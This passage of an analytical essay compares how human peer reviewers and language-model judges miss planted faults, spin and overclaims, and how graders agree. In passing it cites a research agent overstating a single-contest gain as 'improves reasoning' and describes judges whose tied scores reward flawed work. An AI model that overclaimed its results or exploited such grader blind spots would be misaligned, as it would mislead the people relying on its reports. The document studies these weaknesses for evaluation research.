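Auditors also have to defend their work to inspectors. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* describes an experiment with 182 experienced auditors. They planned about 7 more hours of work on a client's unpaid customer bills when inspectors were likely to examine that account, even though the risk of misstatement was the same. They also moved hours away from accounts with a higher risk of misstatement that were less likely to be inspected.

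Graders of research may have a similar incentive. A referee who finds 33% in a table and 31% in the log can show the authors both numbers, but one who thinks the conclusion goes too far has to argue for that view, and the authors can argue back. The audit experiment shows that people put effort where someone will look, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's economic model of workers who neglect tasks that nobody measures. It does not show that people prefer faults that are easy to prove, so that part of the explanation is still a conjecture, and anonymity may weaken the incentive for many referees.

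### Whether the same causes apply to model judges

All of these experiments tested people, and the causes may not carry over to language models. A model judge can be limited in computation instead of time, but if it sees only the manuscript, it can't rerun the code with any amount of computation. Reading the conclusion takes such a judge no more computation than reading the table. The complaints about the AAAI-26 system, which has a separate stage for significance, also suggest that poor judgment isn't just due to a lack of effort.

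Researchers have not established why many models neglect novelty and don't react when a paper's conclusions don't follow from its results. One conjecture is that the cause is training on mathematics and programming problems with automatic tests. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at finding errors that have a definite correction, and much less at deciding whether a claim is too broad.

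Shin and colleagues' comparison of eight models doesn't fit this conjecture well, because o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems, criticised novelty the most, and Llama 3.1 405B, an older kind of model, the least. But the two models differ in too many ways for this to refute the conjecture. A better test would have one model grade papers with the same planted faults before and after training on testable answers, and check whether the gap between numerical and interpretive faults widens.

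### When interpretation is quicker to read

A good objection to the idea that hurried human graders start with the checkable parts is that many of those parts are slow to check. Anyone can read an abstract and a conclusion in a few minutes, while rerunning an experiment may take hours, if the code is even available. Suppose that rerunning the code takes two hours and settles whether the numbers are right with probability 0.8, while comparing the conclusion with the main table takes 5 minutes and settles whether the interpretation is right with probability 0.3. Per minute, the probability is about 0.007 for the code and 0.06 for the conclusion, so the grader should start with the interpretation even if both faults matter equally. This fits well with Teo and colleagues' suggestion that busy reviewers rely on clear writing.

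The objection is probably right about code but less convincing about numbers that a grader can compare on the page. It also partly depends on treating reading as checking. A grader can read in two seconds that a method "improves reasoning" without asking whether one contest is enough to show it. Someone who measured only reading time might then conclude that the grader had examined the interpretation closely.

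An experiment could settle whether time pressure makes graders neglect interpretation. Some reviewers would get half an hour and others half a day to review the same papers. Each paper would contain one planted fault: a number that disagrees with the table, a bug in the code, or a conclusion that the results don't support. The experimenters would record which faults reviewers reported, which files they opened, and how long they spent on each file. If the shorter limit reduced detection of unsupported conclusions much more than detection of wrong numbers, time pressure would be a cause of the neglect. If it mainly reduced detection of bugs, hurried graders would be skipping one of the most checkable parts of the work.

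## How often human reviewers miss conclusions the results do not support

Since the 1990s, medical journals have run simpler versions of this experiment on their own reviewers, planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers reported. They didn't limit the reviewers' time or record which files they opened. The counts are relevant to the second premise, that graders miss a larger share of faults in interpretation than of faults in checkable parts.

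### A trial that never took place

For *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a manuscript about a made-up trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine better than a placebo. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

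The same reviewers missed most of the other errors too, so that figure supports the premise less strongly than it seems to. The 15 who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted a revision found 30%, and the 117 who recommended rejection found 39%. The average across all reviewers was about 34%. This means that about 66% of reviewers missed the average major error, almost exactly the share that missed the unsupported conclusions. About 77% missed the average minor error.

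The 68% may also include reviewers who had good reason to distrust the conclusions but didn't say so. About 65 reviewers noted that the conclusions were unsupported, while 117 recommended rejection, so at least 52 recommended rejection without making this point. A reviewer who has shown that the method is unsound may see no need to add that the conclusions are therefore unsupported.

This is the fairest comparison available because the same people read the same manuscript. But it uses only one set of conclusions, and Baxt and colleagues could have made it more or less obvious that the results did not support those conclusions.

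### Nine major errors in each paper

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest planted-error test, which used 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The test used three papers describing randomised trials, in which patients are assigned to treatments by chance. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors inserted. The test was part of a trial of reviewer training, and the training made little difference.

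Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 34% of the major errors. Baxt and colleagues found similar results ten years earlier at another journal. In *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals, Houghton (2022) adds that between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper and found only about one of the five minor errors.

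Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where something other than chance influences who gets the treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of the others. This error is fairly easy to check, because anyone who knows how randomisation should work can spot it from a description of the procedure. By contrast, Schroter and colleagues specifically say that editors should not count on reviewers to find errors about the study's context. Such errors presumably concern why the study was needed or how it relates to earlier work, and judging that takes knowledge from outside the paper.

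The most-noticed error was checkable, and the errors singled out as missed were closer to interpretation, as the premise predicts. But reviewers often missed the other major errors too. Assuming about half of all reviewers caught the biased randomisation in the first paper, they caught the other eight errors only about 26% of the time on average. Schroter and colleagues describe the planted errors as methodological, so reviewers also missed many faults in the method.

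The number of errors found also depended on the reviewer. If every reviewer of the first paper had had the same 29% chance of finding each major error, independently of the others, the number found would have had a standard deviation of at most √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. Houghton reports 1.9, which means nearly twice the variance. Reviewers who reported one error were therefore more likely to report others, whether because they looked harder, knew more, or wrote longer reviews.

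Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care and one of the reviewers in the experiment, objected to this kind of counting in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had listed three fatal flaws in a paper and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked. She thought the *BMJ*'s staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, whereas she saw it as a scholarly task of interpretation and judgment.

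Her way of reviewing is also standard advice. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, tell reviewers who find a fatal flaw to describe it, say that they did not review the rest, and stop. An experimenter would then count the remaining errors as missed. This could even make reviewers appear to overweight the parts that are easy to check, if they list the flaws that are easiest to prove first.

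However, stopping early can't explain most of the misses. It should have mainly affected reviewers who recommended rejection, since the others hadn't found a flaw they considered fatal. But in both experiments, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't.

### Wrong sums and changed outcomes

Reviewers also miss errors that are easy to check. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones, looking for factual or mathematical discrepancies that anyone could identify without specialist knowledge. The study counted only discrepancies that four of its scientists agreed on. The retracted reports contained 348, or about seven each on average, and the unretracted ones contained 131, or more than two each.

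Some of these faults take a few seconds to verify. In a group of 200 patients, each patient is 0.5% of the total, so a table that lists 18.1% of them as having a condition must be wrong. Researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a trial report with errors like this. The participants missed about 95% of the errors, and most found none. Those who spent longer found somewhat more. They were volunteers approached in person rather than referees deciding on a paper, but they had been told what to look for, which referees usually are not.

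Reviewers also miss changes to a trial's primary outcome, the measure by which researchers will judge the treatment. Researchers usually register this outcome before the trial. If they later report a different one as primary, they may have picked it because it came out well. A reviewer can detect the change by comparing the paper with the registry entry. In one comparison, the usual review process at medical journals caught only 11% of such changes (95% confidence interval 3% to 26%) and 20% of incompletely reported items. Early-career researchers with a checking tool caught 61% of the changes and 86% of the incomplete items, though they also raised more false alarms.

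So the faults could be found, but the usual reviewers had mostly missed them. This supports the objection that a hurried reader skips many of the checkable parts. A registry entry, like an agent's code and logs, is outside the manuscript, so a reviewer has to decide to open it.

### Spin

Researchers can also report every number correctly and still mislead. Khan, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, describe a review of duloxetine, a drug for nerve pain. Its abstract stated that daily doses of 60 and 120 milligrams were effective against pain from diabetic nerve damage. But the abstract left out a fact shown in the full text, that most of the studies behind this claim had a high or unclear risk of bias. This omission is spin because a doctor who reads only the abstract will trust the drug more than the evidence warrants.

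The best-known study of how reviewers deal with spin is by Lazarus and colleagues (2016). According to Khan, Riley and colleagues, reviewers in that study failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the studies they reviewed, and 15% of reviewers asked the authors to add spin to the abstract's conclusion.

The second figure is more troubling because a reviewer who asks for spin makes the paper worse, while one who misses a wrong sum only leaves it unchanged. A reviewer could ask for spin with good intentions, for example by requesting more discussion of what a weak result means for patients.

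A good deal of spin gets into print. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 heart trials that were published in six leading journals and found no statistically significant difference in their primary outcome. There was spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Some authors drew attention to a significant secondary outcome. Others treated the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, when the trial may have been too small to tell them apart.

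These percentages aren't a miss rate, because they leave out any spin that reviewers had already removed. Most of the spin in the conclusions was also of the mildest grade, where the authors admitted that the primary outcome was not significant or expressed some uncertainty. Spin was also especially tempting in the heart trials. Khan, Riley and colleagues looked for the nine most severe types of spin in 114 reviews of treatments for diabetic nerve damage and found spin in only 7.9% of the abstracts.

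Reviewers overlook spin even though they seem to consider conclusions important. Del Mar and Hoffmann describe a survey in which more than 200 reviewers of medical trials ranked checking the conclusions against the results among their most important tasks. The 171 editors in the survey ranked it much lower and mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic mattered. A reviewer who writes what the editor asks for may therefore leave out doubts about the conclusion.

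The result a paper reports can also affect how closely reviewers check the rest of the paper. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, detected fewer errors and gave the methods higher scores, although the methods were identical.

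This makes it hard to treat the two kinds of checking as separate. Reviewers missed errors in the positive version that were caught in the other, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. Reviewers seem to read a paper with an attractive result more leniently throughout, so overstating a finding might also protect the paper's numbers from scrutiny. The experiment didn't test overstatement, though, because the positive version reported a positive result.

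### What changes between submission and publication

Comparing papers before and after review can also show what reviewers notice. Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994) had assessors score both versions of 111 manuscripts at *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 34 aspects of quality. Nearly all 34 aspects improved, with the largest gains in the discussion of limitations, the generalisations, the use of confidence intervals and the tone of the conclusions. Three of these four are interpretive, which is the opposite of what one would expect if reviewers and editors skimmed the interpretation.

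A more recent comparison of 93 trial reports is less flattering to reviewers, but it doesn't show that they neglect conclusions in particular. Authors toned down their conclusions at reviewers' request in 27 cases, as often as they added or clarified details about randomisation and blinding, and more often than they clarified the sample size (15) or the outcomes (16). A third of the reports lacked a sample size calculation, and more than half lacked proper results for the primary outcome. Reviewers also sometimes make the checkable parts worse. In 15 cases they asked for new, unplanned analyses, which raise the risk of finding something by chance.

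Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) used software to compare the first submitted manuscripts of 446 trial reports with the published versions. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.5 to 3.9. Of the 202 manuscripts that mentioned no limitations, 31% mentioned at least one when published. But the strength of the claims, measured by counting hedging words such as "may" and "suggests", hardly changed.

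Authors may find it easier to add a sentence about a small sample than to weaken the claim that the sample can't support, and editors can easily see that the sentence is there. In the agent's report on the 3-point gain, this would mean adding "we used a single seed" to the last page while leaving the claim that the method "improves reasoning" in the abstract. But software that counts hedging words could overlook a real change, such as replacing "patients" with "men over 60", which narrows a claim without hedging it.

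These comparisons can't show how often reviewers miss faults, because they cover only accepted papers and mix the work of reviewers with that of editors, and because nobody knows how many of the original conclusions needed toning down. Still, they make it hard to argue that human reviewers ignore interpretation.

### Comparing the miss rates

Some experiments measure the share of individual reviewers who missed a fault, and others measure the share of papers in which the whole review process missed it. The same miss rate reflects worse on reviewers under the second measure, because a paper usually has more than one reviewer. If two reviewers worked independently and each had a 68% chance of missing a fault, both would miss it 46% of the time.

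| Fault | Who looked | Counted by | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported conclusions | Baxt and colleagues' reviewers | Reviewer | 68% |
| Major errors, on average | Baxt and colleagues' reviewers | Reviewer | about 66% |
| Major errors, on average | Schroter and colleagues' reviewers | Reviewer | 66–71% |
| Discrepancies in tables and figures | 260 volunteers | Reader | about 95% |
| Spin | Reviewers in Lazarus and colleagues' study | Paper | nearly 80% |
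| Changed primary outcome | Usual review at medical journals | Paper | 89% |

When misses are counted the same way, reviewers don't clearly miss interpretive faults more often than checkable ones. About as many reviewers missed unsupported conclusions as missed the average major error, and the review process missed spin slightly less often than it missed changed outcomes. The second premise therefore looks wrong as a general claim about human reviewers without special tools, who miss most faults of every kind.

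Some evidence points the other way, including the errors of context in the *BMJ* experiment and a preliminary study of 12 *BMJ* articles. In the preliminary study, reviewers dealt much better with errors in the research itself (median score 4.5) than with errors in the "mental model" behind it (median score 2), meaning roughly the assumptions that led the researchers to do the research that way. With so few articles, and scores that required judgment, this is suggestive at best. Reviewers may still handle a conclusion that plainly contradicts the table about as well as other faults, but do worse when they have to question the whole approach.

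Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, where some interpretive faults are unusually easy to identify. Medical researchers have normally named the primary outcome in advance, and there is a conventional threshold for statistical significance, so a reader can check the conclusion against both. In Khan, Lateef and colleagues' study, two assessors used a list of known types of spin to judge whether the conclusions contained any, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73 for abstracts and 0.77 for main texts. Machine-learning researchers seldom name a primary outcome in advance, and no registry entry specifies how many benchmarks a method must win to support the claim that it "improves reasoning". Reviewers in that field might do worse than medical reviewers at judging interpretation, and they might also do worse at checking the numbers if that means running someone else's code.

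Tools could also create a gap in detection rates where none existed. In the comparison involving changed outcomes, junior researchers with a tool caught more than five times as many changes as the usual reviewers did. A program that recalculates a table's percentages would find every impossible one. If journals or AI companies automate checks like these and leave the conclusions to unaided readers, review will miss interpretive faults more often than checkable ones, even if those readers are no worse at interpretation than before.

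## How often model judges miss errors of reasoning and of evidence

Planted-error tests are easier to run cleanly on models than on people, because a model can review the same paper many times without remembering it. Researchers can therefore give it the original and a copy with one added fault, and compare the two reviews. Dycke and Gurevych used this method to test whether model reviewers react when a paper's claims no longer follow from its evidence.

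### Breaking the links in a paper's argument

They started with 133 accepted papers from language-processing and machine-learning conferences. GPT-4o mini summarised each paper's goal, listed the findings its authors claimed, and ranked them by importance to that goal. It then linked each finding to the conclusions behind it, and each conclusion to its results. Three researchers checked a sample of the extracted pieces and judged 77% of them accurate.

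Next, the model damaged the argument for the paper's most important finding, in a separate copy for each kind of damage:

- **An inflated finding.** The model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped the conditions on a claim. In one paper, a system that had outperformed certain baselines now outperformed "all existing models".
- **An unsupported conclusion.** The model added a result that no experiment had produced. One paper's 5% gain in accuracy acquired "an even greater improvement of 7%" in another setting.
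- **An altered result.** The model weakened or reversed a result but kept the conclusion that rested on it. In one table, a consistency score fell from 0.907 to 0.807.

A grader can catch the invented 7% by searching the tables for it, and can compare an altered score with the sentence that interprets it. Deciding whether a correlation justifies a causal claim takes more judgment. Even the researchers who checked a sample of the edits often disagreed about individual ones, mostly those to conclusions and findings, though they judged that 90% of the edits made the paper less sound. They disagreed, for example, about whether inserting the word "significant" amounted to a statistical claim.

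Any change to a paper might change a model's review, so Dycke and Gurevych also made copies with only harmless edits. For these, a model switched sentences between active and passive voice, swapped American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. They made 391 damaged copies and 540 with harmless edits.

Twelve review systems then reviewed every version. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many comments in each review concerned the paper's research logic, what share of its statements were positive, and what overall score it gave. A reviewer that detects the damage should, on average, write more about soundness, praise less and score lower. But the damaged copies did not change the reviews significantly more than the harmless ones did in any of the 36 comparisons (twelve systems, three measures), after correction for the number of tests.

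The researchers also built an artificial reviewer to check that their measures could detect a reaction to the planted fault. It took an existing review, added a comment about the fault and lowered the score. It differed clearly from the real systems on all three measures.

Dycke and Gurevych report the combined effect of the three kinds of damage, so their figures don't directly show whether altered results were easier to catch than inflated findings. They score each system by the difference between its reactions to damaged and harmless copies, measured in standard deviations of its reactions to harmless ones. The artificial reviewer scored 1.70. A system that reacted as strongly as the artificial reviewer to altered results, but not to the other damage, would have scored roughly a third of that, or about 0.57. The best real system scored 0.13, so none of the twelve seems to have caught even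 the altered results reliably.

The reviews were so unstable that weaker reactions could have gone undetected. A system's reviews of a paper and of a harmless copy shared at most 57% of their combined points. The systems also ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

### One fault in an agent's work

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as judges of research agents' work. They had a model insert one fault in one place in either an agent's final report or its trace, the record of its reasoning and searches. Two annotators checked every pair of original and damaged versions. Fourteen judges then scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

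Equal scores count as failures, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning faults, presumably because it usually gave both versions the same marks. With marks from 1 to 5 on a few dimensions, one fault in a long trace can easily leave the total unchanged. A tie is still a failure when the scores are used as a reward, because the agent would get the same reward with or without the mistake.

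Even the best judges missed about half of the faults. GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.7% of reasoning faults, and GPT-5.3-Codex caught 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of report faults. The table describes the report categories and gives three strong judges' results on each.

| Fault in the report | What it includes | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Missing topics, drifting off the question | 58 | 39.7% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
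| Faithfulness | Bad citations, important claims without enough evidence, invented facts | 83 | 33.7% | 37.3% | 51.8% |
| Expression | Awkward, repetitive or wordy writing | 30 | 36.7% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Synthesis | Contradictions, gaps in reasoning, poor structure | 29 | 48.3% | 48.3% | 55.2% |

Twelve of the fourteen judges caught a larger share of synthesis faults than of faithfulness faults. The category names make this result look more damaging than it is to the premise that graders miss more in interpretation, because synthesis sounds interpretive and faithfulness sounds like a matter of checking citations. The synthesis faults are all forms of incoherence, and a reader can notice that two paragraphs contradict each other without asking what the evidence shows. Faithfulness faults include claims without enough evidence, which are much closer to the over-claiming in the agent's report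 on the 3-point gain.

GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 29 synthesis faults and 28 of the 83 faithfulness faults, a difference that could be due to chance. All the judges read the same 29 pairs, so their agreement may only mean that those particular faults were easy to spot.

The faults in tool use are better evidence that judges also miss faults they could check. GPT-5.4 noticed 10 of the 11 cases where an agent used the wrong tool. But it caught only 37% of the cases where the agent credited a claim to a source that didn't support it, or stated a fact that no source contained. A judge can check for both of these faults by comparing the claim with the search results in the trace. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on these cases, catching 51.9% of them.

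### Whole reports and single passages

Wang and colleagues suspected that one bad passage has little effect on the score for a long report, so they also had four of the judges mark single passages or steps. When marking a step in a trace, the judge saw everything the agent had done up to that point. All four judges improved in every comparison. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports and from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports and from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning.

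These gains may be larger than a developer would get in practice, because the judge was shown the damaged passage directly. Someone grading a new report doesn't know where the faults are, and has to combine the marks for all the passages into one score, which could again hide a single bad passage.

The results also depended on the rubric. When judges gave reports a single overall mark without a rubric, marking by passage improved GPT-5.4's result by less than 3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 23.2%. For reasoning traces, rubrics had mixed effects and sometimes made weaker judges worse.

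Judges were better at noticing some faults when they had the full text, such as a report drifting off its topic or an agent summarising its findings without asking what was still missing. Over-claiming may often be easier to notice this way too. The sentence "the method improves reasoning" looks fine on its own, and a judge can only tell that it goes too far by also seeing that the evidence comes from one mathematics contest.

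Developers also use judges to pick the best of several drafts. Judges were even less accurate when they had to score the original higher than each of four to seven damaged versions.

### Story against correctness

The benchmark that Biswas and colleagues built for the AAAI-26 review system separates interpretation from checking more cleanly. GPT-5.4 planted 783 faults, one at a time, in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The faults fall into five categories, matching the system's five stages. Biswas and colleagues compared the full system with a review from a single prompt, and used a model to decide whether each review had identified the planted fault. Two people also checked 35 of the faults to see whether a reviewer should raise them.

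| Category | What the matching stage examines | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system | Faults both people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
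| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | Novelty and comparison with published work | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |

The single-prompt reviewer missed 65% of the faults in story and 74% of those in significance, but only 39% of those in correctness, which fits the premise well.

The figure for significance is the least reliable because more than half of the sampled faults were too minor to deserve a comment. If the single-prompt reviewer ignored all such faults, it caught about 61% of the serious ones in significance (0.26 ÷ 3/7) and 71% in correctness, so most of the gap between those two categories disappears. The same adjustment gives only 42% for story. These are rough estimates, with only six to eight faults checked per category, but they suggest that the gap between story and correctness is real.

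The full system nearly closed that gap, with 67% against 76%. The story stage alone also caught 67% of the story faults, so the improvement came from examining the story separately, not from the later rounds of self-criticism. The underlying model could evidently find many of these faults, but a general request for a review didn't get it to look for them. The significance stage caught 53% of the significance faults, but only 45% reached the final review.

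These results are compatible with the AAAI participants' complaints about the system's judgment of novelty and significance, because spotting an inserted false claim about a paper's contribution is easier than deciding how much a real contribution is worth.

### Claims that go slightly too far

Many planted faults contradict something else in the paper, but a real overclaim can depend on one word. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven model judges notice such small changes. They took claims that the evidence supported and edited each one as little as possible to make it go beyond the evidence. Three people compared each pair without knowing which version had been edited, and the team kept an edit only if most of them judged that it made the claim too strong. The model judges also saw claims with harmless changes to formatting, tone or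 word order.

The judges changed their verdict after only 32% of the overclaiming edits. They were responding to the meaning of the claims, since they changed their verdict after about 5% of the harmless edits.

They were better at noticing that a claim covered more than before than that it sounded more certain:

| Edit | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
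| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions under which the effect appeared | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a standing property | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |

All seven judges noticed wider coverage more often than greater certainty, by an average of about 12 percentage points. If the pattern holds for full reports, a judge would be more likely to question the agent's step from one contest to "reasoning" than its confidence in a single run.

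The 32% only approximates a detection rate, because Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and used a cut-off to turn them into verdicts. A judge that lowered its score slightly without crossing the cut-off counts as having missed the problem. But these judges assessed one claim at a time, whereas a judge of a whole paper first has to find the sentence that claims too much.

Models may also recognise an overclaim and still not mention it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 questions that nobody had yet studied. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra identified 98% of them as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models also overstated what related papers had established, but recognised most of these overstatements when asked separately to check them against the full texts. These models were answering questions,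 not grading papers, but the AAAI system similarly found far more faults in a paper's story when one stage asked about it directly.

### Whether models check the numbers

The premise holds only if models are also better at catching faults in the checkable parts. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt that told it what to check. The table shows the share of errors caught in the machine-learning papers, first with the short prompt and then with the long one.

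| Planted error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% → 91% | 56% → 84% | 4% → 58% |
| Mathematics | 78% → 91% | 40% → 78% | 11% → 62% |
| General issues | 69% → 84% | 67% → 69% | 29% → 58% |
| Citations | 29% → 58% | 13% → 58% | 0% → 27% |

Even with the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught four in five wrong numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught just over half and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost none, and both caught a larger share of general issues than of wrong numbers. So not all models check numbers by default. The long prompt led Claude Opus 4.7 to catch many more wrong numbers but barely changed its rate for general issues, which suggests that detailed instructions can create an imbalance between the two as well as correct one.

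The "general issues" category ranges from typos and broken cross-references to sweeping generalisations that the paper doesn't support, so it doesn't measure interpretation. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out interpretive judgment, novelty and missing controls because these are harder to quantify and mostly lack a clear right answer.

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, although anyone can check a citation by opening the cited paper. In astrophysics, where the models seem to know the literature less well, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught only 18% of them. A review system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47%.

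A model that is able to check something won't necessarily do so. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, could run programs and download papers. On the astrophysics papers, with the short prompt, it wrote no multi-line scripts and caught 42% of the wrong numbers. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 such scripts and caught 91%, but it still never opened a cited paper.

More checking can also produce more false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues examined the faults that models reported in unaltered papers. They judged 30% of the mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning to be false, compared with 3% of the general complaints. A judge that looks hard for mathematical errors could therefore lower the scores of papers whose mathematics is correct.

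Whether model judges check numbers well and skim interpretation depends on the model and its instructions. The older review systems checked neither reliably, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed most wrong numbers when the prompt was short. A strong model with detailed instructions now catches 80 to 90% of wrong numbers, but there is no comparable figure for overclaims. The 32% that Chen and colleagues found comes from other judges and a different task, so the size of the gap is unknown. The fairest comparison is between story and correctness in the AAAI benchmark, where the same model read the same kind of paper. There, the premise holds for a general prompt but only weakly for a system that examines the story separately. This makes the premise more plausible for model judges than for human reviewers, who missed both kinds of fault about equally often.

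## Whether graders agree more about checkable items than about interpretation

An experimenter who plants a fault can count how many graders miss it, but nobody has a known right answer for how important a result is. Researchers can instead ask two graders the same question and see whether their answers match. The third premise is that independent graders' answers match more often for checkable components than for interpretive ones. Whether that is true depends partly on how researchers measure agreement.

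### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two graders each judge whether 100 criticisms of a paper are correct, and they give the same answer for 86 of them. Their raw agreement is 86%, but some of those matches would occur even if both answered at random. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 correct for this with the same formula,

(*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

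Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement, *p*<sub>e</sub>. For kappa, it is how often two graders would match if each answered at random in their usual proportions. If both say "correct" 89% of the time, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.80. For a yes-or-no question, AC1 uses 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "correct" answers, which gives only 0.20. In effect, AC1 treats most matches as genuine when nearly all the answers are the same.

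| | Answers evenly divided | Most answers "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 43 | 82 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 43 | 4 |
| One says each (7 each way) | 14 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

At least one grader called 18 of the criticisms in the right-hand column incorrect, but the graders agreed on only 4 of those. AC1 is high because the graders agree about most criticisms, but kappa is low because they seldom agree on which ones are incorrect. The low kappa is a concern for anyone who wants scores that separate good work from bad, since two graders could agree perfectly by approving everything.

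### Experts rating criticisms of papers

The right-hand column closely resembles a real result from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers' human referees wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote the others. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones. If a correct criticism was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether it came with enough evidence. A second scientist independently rated the criticisms of 27 of the papers.

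| Question | Possible answers | Criticisms rated twice | Raw agreement | Expected by chance (from kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 2 | 908 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 2 | 583 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Is it significant? | 3 | 743 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The scientists agreed much less about significance than about correctness when measured by raw agreement and AC1, as the premise predicts, but slightly more when measured by kappa. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because most of the answers to the two yes-or-no questions were "yes", which lowers kappa.

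The question about whether the evidence is sufficient also gives a mixed result. Answering it takes the same kind of judgment as deciding whether a conclusion follows from its results, so the premise predicts low agreement. Kappa was lowest for this question, but raw agreement and AC1 were highest. The scientists answered it only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct and worth making, and they found the evidence sufficient more than nine times in ten, which probably explains the high raw agreement.

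The scientists agreed less about significance than about correctness partly because significance had three possible answers instead of two. They could rate a criticism significant, marginally significant or not significant. They chose these levels about 55%, 29% and 17% of the time when rating criticisms from the AI reviewers and each paper's best and worst human reviewers. If disagreements between levels were proportional to how common the levels are, merging the top two would raise agreement to about 81%, close to the figure for correctness, while merging the bottom two would raise it only to about 66%. These rough estimates suggest that experts may largely agree on whether a criticism belongs in a review, but agree much less on whether it is important.

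Kappa also depended on who had written the criticism. For AI criticisms, it was 0.47 for correctness, 0.29 for evidence and 0.22 for significance, which roughly fits the premise that graders agree more about checkable items. For human criticisms, it was 0.12, 0.06 and 0.34. One possible reason for the difference is that many AI mistakes are easy to confirm. The scientists complained 37 times that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper, which anyone can check by finding the passage.

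Model judges showed a similar pattern. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same criticisms, it agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time on correctness, 85.6% on evidence and 56.7% on significance. The scientists agreed with one another about as often.

### What AI reviewers chose to criticise

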